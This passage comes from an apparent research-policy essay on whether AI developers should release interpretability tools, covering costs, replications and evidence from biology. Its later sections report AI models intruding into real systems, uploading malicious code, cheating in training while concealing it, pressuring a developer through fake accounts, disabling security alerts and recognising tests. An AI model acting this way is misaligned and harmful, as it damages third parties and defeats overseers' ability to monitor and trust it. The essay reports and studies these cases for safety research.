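Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further than Shabalin and Piotrowski in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misdiagnosed superposition and can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had helped find the example that introduced the idea of superposition.

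Cammarata's evidence from image models concerns InceptionV1, the network in which researchers first described superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with a modernized architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but didn't combine unrelated ones. He also re-examined the original example, in which information about cars seemed to be hidden among dog neurons, and found that no later neuron uses that combination.

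He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3 32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He explains most of the apparent mixtures as one concept that branched into related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron had unrelated jobs.

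Some OpenAI staff called the essay a historic breakthrough. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, according to a post quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which lists Leo Gao among those who thought the essay was merely fine. Mowshowitz considers it good work but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and how broad a single job can be.

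Other evidence conflicts with his account for weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents when they looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range. Also, a person who expects one unifying idea may always find one. A stricter test would have someone use a neuron's description to predict its activity on new text, including text that activates it weakly.

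Korznikov and colleagues also produced something that looks like superposition by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons, and one responded to body parts, expressions of time and other unrelated things. Cammarata claims that networks with less capacity form broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones. The disagreement may arise because the smaller layer was trained only to copy the larger one's outputs and never learned language itself.

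If Cammarata is right, released dictionaries for MLP layers would lose much of their purpose, and outsiders would gain more from open weights and good neuron browsers. Residual-stream dictionaries might stay useful longer, because the residual stream has no neurons of its own to examine, but researchers might still prefer to trace which neurons wrote to it instead of using a dictionary.

### Discovering unknown concepts

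The main defence of dictionaries is stated in the title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). A probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already have an idea to test, whereas a dictionary can suggest one. Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, based on his team's work at Google DeepMind. He calls sparse autoencoders "pretty great" for finding unexpected explanations, but says probes and steering vectors work better once the concept is known.

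In Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed the data, which also made the best-performing linear probe more trustworthy. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

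Simple methods can match the dictionaries even here. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop, while human ones often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that the probe was most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. The dictionary's remaining advantage was convenience, because Neuronpedia already had tools for inspecting latents.

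Marks sees another use, for cases where the researcher knows the problem but has no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier learns to guess professions from biographies in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. A researcher can switch off the latents for gender without collecting counterexamples. Marks's team did this successfully, but deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. He still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists, which may be the case for deception.

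Newer training methods correct some faults, such as absorption, but the evidence that they make dictionaries more useful is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka, and found that the newer ones were only slightly better for probing, with no statistically significant difference. The dictionaries they tested came from a separate research project, not a frontier developer.

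In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained their own transcoders with latents that are either fully on or fully off, which removes hard-to-interpret weak activations. The average latent became easier to interpret, but some latents were active on more than half of all tokens and made little sense. When they gave frequently active latents more weight, the ordinary transcoders scored slightly better.

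### Do negative results count in favour of release?

The answer depends partly on which tests needed the released dictionaries.

| Test | Dictionaries | Researchers' ties to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Google DeepMind's, Llama Scope and a research project's | Two authors at Google DeepMind |
| Wu and colleagues | Google DeepMind's | None apparent |
| Smith and colleagues | Google DeepMind's, some with further training | Google DeepMind staff |
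| Paulo and Belrose | Their own | None apparent |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | 13 public sets, including Google DeepMind's, and their own | Anthropic employee and fellow |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Their own | None apparent |
| Quirke and colleagues | Their own | None apparent |

A university group could have afforded to train its own dictionaries for the few layers that the probing and steering tests used, but defenders of the method could have blamed any failure on the training. A failure of Google DeepMind's own dictionaries is much harder to dismiss, because specialists trained them with far more computing power. Several groups tested dictionaries from the same release, so their results also reinforce one another.

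Google DeepMind cited both outside papers when it moved researchers away from the method. Outsiders had used the company's free tools to show the tools' limits, which helped the company decide what to work on. This benefits alignment research because researchers can spend their time on better methods.

However, the release may also have contributed to the over-investment that Smith and colleagues described. Free dictionaries made it easy for newcomers to start projects with sparse autoencoders, and the main tests against simple baselines came six months or more after Gemma Scope. Developers could reduce over-investment by publishing these comparisons alongside the dictionaries, so that users know from the start when a simple probe would work better.

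## Would publishing the paper alone have done as much?

A paper is often enough for small experiments. In October 2024, a researcher outside Anthropic rebuilt one of the company's methods within three days of publication, probably for less than $50 of computing. A paper is much less helpful to someone who needs dictionaries for every layer of a large model or doesn't know how to train a dictionary. Nobody appears to have directly measured how much releasing tools adds to publishing a paper. The best evidence comes from methods that Anthropic published without tools, tools that other groups built, and studies of shared materials in biology.

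### What a tool adds to a paper

The most obvious benefit of releasing the dictionaries is that outside researchers don't have to make their own. By the earlier estimates, training alone costs about $600 for one wide dictionary on Gemma 3 27B and $180,000 for the sets that cover every layer.

Released code saves outsiders some programming, but they may be able to get the same result in other ways. OpenAI's autoencoder code included fast GPU routines that skip the zeros when the decoder adds up its few active latents. In the joint circuit-tracing review by Lindsey and colleagues, EleutherAI timed these routines on about a million activations with 128 active latents each. They took 0.84 seconds, compared with 8.35 for a simple sparse routine in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. But another PyTorch routine took 0.87 seconds and was almost twice as fast as OpenAI's on the backward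 pass, which training also requires. Google DeepMind wrote its own version from OpenAI's ideas.

A shared dictionary also makes results easier to compare, because it removes one difference between studies' methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods were too different for a direct comparison.

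Finally, a release lets outsiders check the developer's claims on the original object, so nobody can blame a failed check on a poor copy.

### Rebuilding the crosscoder

The three-day replication shows both how quickly experts can work from a paper and what they still lack. On 25 October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders in what they called a preliminary note. Besides covering several layers, a crosscoder can compare two versions of a model, such as a base model and its chat version. For each token, the researchers join the two models' activations into one long vector and train a dictionary on it. Each latent then has a separate decoder direction for each model, and the lengths of the two directions can be compared:

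r = ‖d_chat‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

If the chat direction has a length of 0.9 and the base direction 0.1, r is 0.9 and the latent is specific to the chat model. If the lengths are equal, r is 0.5 and both models share the latent.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* was online by 28 October, with a trained crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the code and a demonstration. Connor Kissane had trained the crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens. As in Anthropic's note, the two models being compared shared most latents, and smaller groups belonged mainly to one model or the other.

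The post doesn't give a cost, but a rough estimate is $32. Running both models over the text takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training the crosscoder adds less than a tenth to that. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 13 hours, at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier.

Kissane had help that most readers of the note didn't have. Neel Nanda suggested the project and shared code for training another kind of crosscoder, and he and Arthur Conmy advised on the training. Sharkey and colleagues list both at Google DeepMind. A university group without those contacts would probably have needed longer.

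The replication also left unclear why about 225 latents were specific to the chat model and only about 60 to the base model. The imbalance could come from Gemma itself or from the training setup, and Kissane didn't know what training data Anthropic had used. He also had little basis for judging his crosscoder's quality, because there were no other public crosscoders to compare it with. Anthropic's original crosscoder and code would have helped with both problems.

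### Rebuilding larger tools

In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time. The public could briefly talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version that Anthropic had steered towards the topic of the Golden Gate Bridge, but the company did not release the autoencoders. Even if it had, they would have been of limited use without access to Sonnet's activations.

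Outsiders could still apply the method to open models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* appeared on 10 January 2025, about eight months later. Goodfire started from a training recipe that Anthropic had published in April 2024 without a trained dictionary. Kissane also used that recipe for his crosscoder, so at least two outside projects built on it.

Goodfire tested whether its latents could make the Llama models talk like a pirate or sound melancholy, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring the answers. Goodfire didn't publish the cost. The eight months are also a poor guide to how long the work took, because Goodfire trained an autoencoder for an earlier Llama model during that time.

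Circuit tracing is a mixed case because the library came out only 63 days after the papers of 27 March 2025. EleutherAI and Goodfire had independent versions by early August, at most 19 weeks after the papers.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives enough detail to estimate the computing cost. The company trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents for GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens. Its 12 encoders and 78 decoders have about 3.4 billion weights in total. One training run takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would cost about $14 in GPU time on the same assumptions as before. Even dozens of failed runs would have cost less than a few weeks of an engineer's salary.

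Goodfire wrote its own code for computing and pruning graphs but used Anthropic's viewer. Its transcoder averaged 79 active latents, and the replacement model matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results.

Anthropic also helped these groups, and Lin says it spent "significant time" doing so. If the company had published the paper and then answered no questions, the replications would probably have been slower or less accurate.

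### Did follow-up work increase after the tools appeared?

The dates don't settle this, because circuit tracing existed as a paper without a library for only nine weeks, too short for most research projects. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* attributes renewed interest in circuit analysis largely to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which suggests that the Biology paper attracted much of the interest. But visitors to Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025, and many of them probably couldn't have done so without the hosted tool.

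For crosscoders, the note and the public copy appeared too close together for anyone to separate their effects. MATS's *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) describes another replication in November, also on Gemma 2 2B. The trainees, working under Nanda, trained their own crosscoder at almost the same point in the model. They may have started before Kissane's was public, but the release didn't prevent the duplication.

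Outside researchers continued to copy Anthropic's methods on small models. Anthropic's "stage-wise model diffing" tracks how a model's features change during further training. In March 2025, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the key results on a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters. They had trained it as a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The features that changed most were often relevant to that behaviour. The researchers used a published method to study hidden behaviour, then released their own code and models.

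Anthropic also continued its own work, and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active often and respond to unrelated things. Kissane had already found the latents specific to the base model hard to understand, so outsiders could see a weakness of the method almost immediately.

### Who else would have built the tools?

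Other groups have built many similar tools. The table leaves out tools by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although Nanda co-wrote the first entry.

| Builder | What it released | When it was public | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Transcoder code | 2024 | Tested on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters |
| An academic group | Llama Scope dictionaries | By early 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B |
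| Goodfire | Sparse autoencoders | January 2025 | Layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B |
| EleutherAI | Software for training transcoders and drawing graphs | By August 2025 | Users train their own transcoders |
| Andy Arditi | Sparse autoencoders | September 2025 | gpt-oss 20B |
| OpenMOSS | Transcoders and an attention replacement | By April 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B |
| Meta | TopK transcoders | By April 2026 | Separate transcoders for each layer, compatible with circuit-tracer |
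| Decode Research | Sparse autoencoders | 2026 | One layer in each of three Gemma 4 models |
| Alibaba | Dictionaries | By October 2026 | Qwen models |

Several of these builders had their own reasons for training autoencoders. Goodfire uses its autoencoders in its interpretability service, and Meta's researchers needed theirs for a paper. Even if Google DeepMind had released nothing, someone would very probably have trained autoencoders for a few layers of a popular open model.

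Without Gemma Scope 2, outsiders would probably have waited much longer for a comprehensive set of interpretability tools for a large model, or never had one. Goodfire covered a 70-billion-parameter model, but only at one layer, and nothing in the table is clearly comparable to Gemma Scope 2.

The builders are also less independent of the developers than the table suggests. Google DeepMind's Nanda helped with the 2024 transcoders, the crosscoder replication and the MATS project. If the company had stopped releasing tools, he might have supported more outside projects, or the company might have prevented him from doing that too.

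AI coding assistants are making released software easier to replace. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that building an interpretability tool was often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". Released code therefore loses more value than released dictionaries, because an assistant can write a training program but somebody still has to pay for the GPUs to run it. Testing tools also becomes more important, since many people can now produce them faster than anyone can test them.

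### What sharing did for research in biology

Economists have measured the effect of sharing physical research materials, an effect that is much harder to measure for AI tools. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) studied whether a paper attracts more citations once its materials enter a biological resource centre, a library that authenticates, stores and distributes materials such as cell lines.

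A simple comparison would exaggerate the effect, because libraries tend to receive the more important materials. Furman and Stern therefore used three collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest of these libraries, for reasons unrelated to demand. Two moved because their host institutions had funding problems, and the third because the scientist who ran it changed jobs. They matched each of the 108 papers from these collections with a similar paper, usually from the same journal and year.

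The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a paper had 10 citations a year before its cell line moved and 18 afterwards, while its matched paper fell from 5 to 4. The matched paper lost 20%, so we would expect the first to fall from 10 to 8, and 18 is 125% more than that. In one main version of the analysis, the estimated increase was also 125%, and estimates across versions ranged from 57% to 135%. The increase was about 40% soon after the move and more than 125% ten years later.

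Selection also had a large effect. In one version, the papers with deposited materials had 112% more citations than their matches for reasons other than the deposit, and the deposit added more than 70%. Comparing machine learning papers with and without public code would raise the same problem, because strong teams may be more likely to release code, and their papers might attract more citations even without it.

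The gain was also larger for less prominent work. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, citations rose by 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and by 70% for those in leading ones. Furman and Stern think certification may be part of the reason, because a library's check matters more when readers are less sure of the original result.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied genetically engineered mice. DuPont controlled patents on two techniques and required costly licences even from academic researchers. Agreements in 1998 and 1999 with the US National Institutes of Health let a non-profit laboratory distribute the mice under a simple licence. The study compared citations to papers about these mice with citations to papers about mice the agreements didn't affect.

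Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, gives results from 2,171 papers, 130 of them about affected mice. Citations to those 130 were 30% higher than otherwise expected. The increase was 47% for "Cre-lox" mice, which had been very hard to obtain, and 27% for cancer-prone "Oncomice", which already circulated informally. Citations by senior authors who hadn't cited a given paper before rose by 38%, while the 14% rise among previous citers wasn't statistically significant.

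These figures are less certain than they look. When the analysis allowed the affected papers to follow their own trend, the immediate increase was only about 15%, with further growth of about 5% a year. However, the published version of *Of Mice and Academics* reports that openness didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice, so easier access apparently didn't discourage people from making new tools.

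Both studies suggest that releases could bring new people into interpretability. The percentages don't carry over, for several reasons:

- Nobody can grow a particular cell line from its description in a paper, but a researcher can train a similar dictionary from a published recipe. The effect of releasing a single dictionary is therefore probably smaller. A set that covers every layer is closer to the biological cases, because so few groups could replace it.
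- A cell library checks what it distributes, whereas anyone can upload a dictionary.
- AI companies choose which tools to release and when, so researchers can't rely on accidents of timing to separate the effect of release from the quality of the work.
- Citations measure attention. A paper that uses Gemma Scope to detect deception counts as much as one that shows it can't.

### A worked estimate

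A simple model shows which unknowns matter most. Suppose N research groups use a released dictionary over T months, at a steady rate, and each saves an amount s by not having to train its own. There is also a probability p that someone else would have released an adequate substitute d months later. The saving attributable to the release is

V = N × s × [(1 − p) + p × d/T]

The first term in the brackets covers the case with no substitute. The second covers the groups that would have needed the dictionary before the substitute arrived.

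The middle saving is the $600 computing estimate from earlier plus two weeks of a researcher's time at $2,000 a week. All the inputs here except the $600 estimate are hypothetical.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that use it (N) | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| Saving per group (s) | $1,000 | $4,600 | $10,000 |
| Chance of a substitute (p) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Delay before the substitute (d) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
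| Period of use (T) | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Total saving (V) | $4,250 | $253,000 | $2,550,000 |

The middle case is 100 × $4,600 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = $253,000. That is more than the $180,000 estimated for the dictionaries that cover every layer of the 27B base model, but it might not also cover the chat versions, the smaller models and the salaries. If a developer would have trained the dictionaries for its own research anyway, the benefit of releasing them only has to exceed the cost of packaging and support.

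The high result is 600 times the low one, so the model can't show whether a particular release was worthwhile. It does show that the chance of a substitute matters as much as the number of users. A tool with 100 users that somebody else was about to release could add less than a tool with 20.

The model also holds only if every group would have paid to train its own dictionary. Some would have chosen another project, and for them the benefit is only the difference in value between the two. This matters most for circuit tracing on large models. Ten groups wouldn't each have spent $180,000 on transcoders, so multiplying the two numbers would greatly overstate the saving. Most of the value there comes from research that otherwise wouldn't have happened, which can't be measured from prices.

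A release's effect on what researchers work on could outweigh the savings. At $2,000 a week, ten researchers cost about $1 million a year. If ten people left an unproductive method a year earlier because of tests on a released dictionary, that would be worth about four times the middle estimate. But the release would do more harm than good on these numbers if free dictionaries led ten people to spend an extra year on the same method.

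### What releases cost besides training

A software release needs much more upkeep than a paper because users find bugs, models change and software libraries stop working together. Circuit-tracer has received this upkeep, but OpenAI's debugger largely hasn't. Some evidence from biology supports spending money on upkeep. Furman and Stern roughly calculated that resource centres reduce the cost per citation by a factor of ten, MIT News reported, although Stern considers these centres badly funded.

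A larger concern is that interpretability research could help developers make AI more capable faster than it helps make AI safe. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan conclude in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) that there is no general answer to whether such work should be published, and that the decision depends mainly on how much a piece of work helps alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities.

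The commenters disagree about the size of the risk. One argues that capability improvements are easier than understanding, and that many more people have incentives to pursue them. They would recruit alignment researchers through selective workshops instead of open publication. Another commenter doubts that interpretability is especially likely to increase capabilities. On that view, researchers should hold back particular results that look dangerous, but the field doesn't need a special rule.

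Part of the debate concerned H3, a language model design whose designers drew on interpretability work. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan writes that, as far as he knows, no idea from interpretability work had produced a real capability advance that lasted as models grew. He adds that a single success could have a very large effect, so the lack of examples is only somewhat reassuring.

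Christopher Potts of Stanford takes a different view from Chan in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, saying that studying attention mechanisms has led to many fundamental improvements in models. Their disagreement is partly about definitions, because Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability, while Chan is discussing work that model designers explicitly credited.

Most of this risk probably comes from the paper rather than the tool. An AI company that finds a useful idea in a paper has the engineers and computing power to rebuild the tool, as Goodfire did on a small scale. Publishing the method but withholding the tool would therefore slow small safety groups more than large developers. The argument is weaker for tools that are expensive to rebuild or that many people could use to try out improvements.

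Tools that help researchers study the safeguards of open models can also make those safeguards easier to remove.

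## What can only be done inside the company?

A developer's own staff can use interpretability tools on models that outsiders can't inspect. They can read the activations of a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, search the data it learned from, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour with real users. In 2026, Anthropic used this access to audit models before release and to investigate why some of them had broken into real computer systems.

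### Work that depends on private material

Finding the cause of a model's fault can require the training data as well as the weights. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's announcement of NLAs, the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Outsiders with only the weights could have read the same activations, but they could not have searched the training data.

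OpenAI relies on private records too. Its post on measuring alignment describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout a model's reinforcement learning, which helps OpenAI decide whether to continue, change or pause the training. OpenAI also monitors models at work inside the company, and outsiders learn about the cases it finds only if it publishes them. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

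The company also compared models' behavior in tests and in real use. Models that often "metagame", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

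The post covers fixed tests, observation of training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. None of these approaches involves reading the model's activations. Much of what insiders can do therefore has little to do with interpretability tools, and releasing those tools doesn't enable outsiders to do it.

### Unspoken suspicion during safety tests

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One simulated scenario tests whether Claude resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also learns something compromising about the engineer. Recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that such a scenario looks like a test, which makes their good behaviour less informative.

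Even when Claude voiced no suspicion, the auditors could find signs of it in the NLA's explanations of Claude's activations, some of which contained statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced any. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

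The low figure for real conversations suggests that the NLA's explanations don't mention tests at random. But benchmark problems also look different from ordinary chats, and the explanations could partly reflect that difference in the text, whether or not Claude treats the situation as a test.

It's also hard to say how much a figure like 16% weakens a safety test. Suppose Claude takes no destructive action in 1,000 runs. By a standard rule of thumb, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. If the evaluator discards 160 runs in which Claude suspected a test, the limit rises only to 3 in 840, or about 0.36%. But this assumes that the NLA catches every case of suspicion and that Claude is no more suspicious in situations where it would be more likely to misbehave. If Claude would have deleted files in all 160 runs if it had believed they were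 real, the true rate would be 16%.

A steering experiment can show whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Nanda describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests but was also much better than earlier models at recognising them. The researchers computed the direction separating its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" from those on prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it during the tests. Sonnet seemed to stop treating them as tests, so Anthropic could use them again to look for misalignment. Nanda stresses that this simple subtraction worked without any contribution from the long effort to reverse-engineer models. Any outsider could compute such a direction on an open model, but only Anthropic could do it on Sonnet.

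### Cheating on a training task

Anthropic has published less about the second case. Mythos Preview cheated on a task during training, and the NLA's explanations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. The NLA thus added information about concealment to the behavioural fact of cheating, which matters because a model that conceals its cheating is more dangerous than one that has merely found a shortcut.

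The evidence for concealment is also weaker, because an NLA's descriptions of intentions are hard to verify. Anthropic covers the case in one sentence of its announcement and doesn't say what other evidence it had. Outsiders can't check the claim because they don't have the activations.

Investigators also couldn't have caught the cheating by running an NLA over the whole training run. At 300 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of one 10,000-token transcript means generating 3 million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, so investigators need some other sign of trouble to know where to look.

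### Why Claude broke into real systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a breach involving its own agents, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, Claude has to break into fictional systems and find hidden information. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left it connected to the real internet. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* (2026) describes the three incidents that Anthropic found:

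- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and took login details and several hundred lines of data. It did this in four runs and recognised each time that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Its written reasoning had called this "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.
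- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 real targets. It was the only one of the three to stop by itself.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

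The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* (2026), the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but couldn't. It then found a real organisation's machine, used a password it came across to take control, and viewed one person's private information. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it said 79% of the time that the machine was built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that the machine was real but still part of the exercise.

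All of these findings come from text, either what the models wrote as they worked or how they answered later. Researchers needed access to private transcripts and an unreleased version of Opus 4.6, but not to activations. Examining activations could help check whether a model was sincere. For example, researchers could look for signs that Opus 4.7 still believed the company was a bystander when it wrote the opposite. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December that his interpretability team had invested heavily in these investigations because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

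In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to failed security procedures and two alignment problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. But according to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. A company has a strong interest in which explanation people accept, so the planned METR investigation is worth more than another internal one.

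A separate incident shows the value of a second investigator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access when the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may realise they are in a test. The steering experiment on Sonnet addressed this kind of question, and someone with access to the newer models' activations could try it on them.

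### How the developers' priorities have changed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already stopped prioritising basic work on sparse autoencoders when Nanda presented its "pragmatic" approach. Researchers now start with a goal that matters for safety, such as making a model believe that it isn't in a test. They then pick a task they can measure on today's models to test whether their work is useful. They still explore out of curiosity, but aim to check after two weeks whether they have found something they can validate. For example, they had recently been reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 and finding a lot of strange behaviour.

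Nanda includes work that doesn't use a model's internals, as long as interpretability researchers are especially good at it. Suppose a model puts a security flaw into important monitoring code. The cause might be sabotage or just confusion, and Nanda thinks a company won't respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. The intrusions of 2026 were cases of this kind.

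Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research, including on how models generalise from their training.

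One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to how they think. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will need to read activations. Lindsey also cites the growing need to investigate real incidents and explain them to the public.

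Neither company has said it will release fewer tools. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 after its priorities changed, and Anthropic released NLAs, HeadVis and the Jacobian lens while its priorities were changing. But the type of release may change. The developers have less reason to train large sets of dictionaries for their own research, and without that reason they would be paying the full cost just to release them. Published investigations and quick methods for reading activations fit the new priorities better.

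Monitors may be harder to share than dictionaries. A monitor trained to detect deception in Claude needs Claude's activations, which outsiders can't access, so they couldn't run it. Publishing its details might also help someone train or prompt a model to avoid detection. A developer could avoid both problems by releasing a version for an open model, as Anthropic did with NLAs, though that takes extra work.

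Tighter security could make Anthropic's research code even harder to share, though the company may produce more safety research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

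### Do findings on small models hold for large ones?

If results on small open models don't hold for frontier models, in-house work is much more valuable than anything outsiders can do with released tools. The evidence that they hold is mixed, and it is stronger for methods than for findings. Circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens gave similar results on Claude and on smaller open models, though one attempt to use the lens on the tiny GPT-2 failed.

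Findings about behaviour seem to transfer less well, because small models may lack the behaviour, as Hanna and Ameisen found with planning. Nanda similarly says researchers couldn't really study test awareness a year earlier because models weren't capable enough.

Cammarata's work on neurons provides some evidence in the other direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 307,200 of them. His estimate for the much larger Qwen3 32B was about 90%. If the two estimates are at all comparable, larger models may be easier to interpret than small ones. In his essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

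With a sample of 500, chance would shift the 70% figure by only about four points either way. The greater uncertainty is whether understanding single neurons is enough to understand a model. Nanda worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning, such as "pointed objects", could contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active together with others. Despite Cammarata's claim, the Hindustan Times article also says it is too early to tell whether the approach will work on frontier models.

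Companies also have trouble applying findings from one model to another. After the Opus 4.6 incident, Anthropic said that many of the behaviours involved had changed considerably in later generations of Claude. OpenAI also warns that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next. An audit of one Claude model therefore provides little evidence about a successor with different training, and the company has to repeat the work.

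Nobody appears to have checked a list of findings from small open models to see which hold in a frontier model. Only the developers can do this for their own models. It would take few resources compared with training a new set of dictionaries, and outsiders would learn which of their results are likely to matter.

### Independence and the move inside

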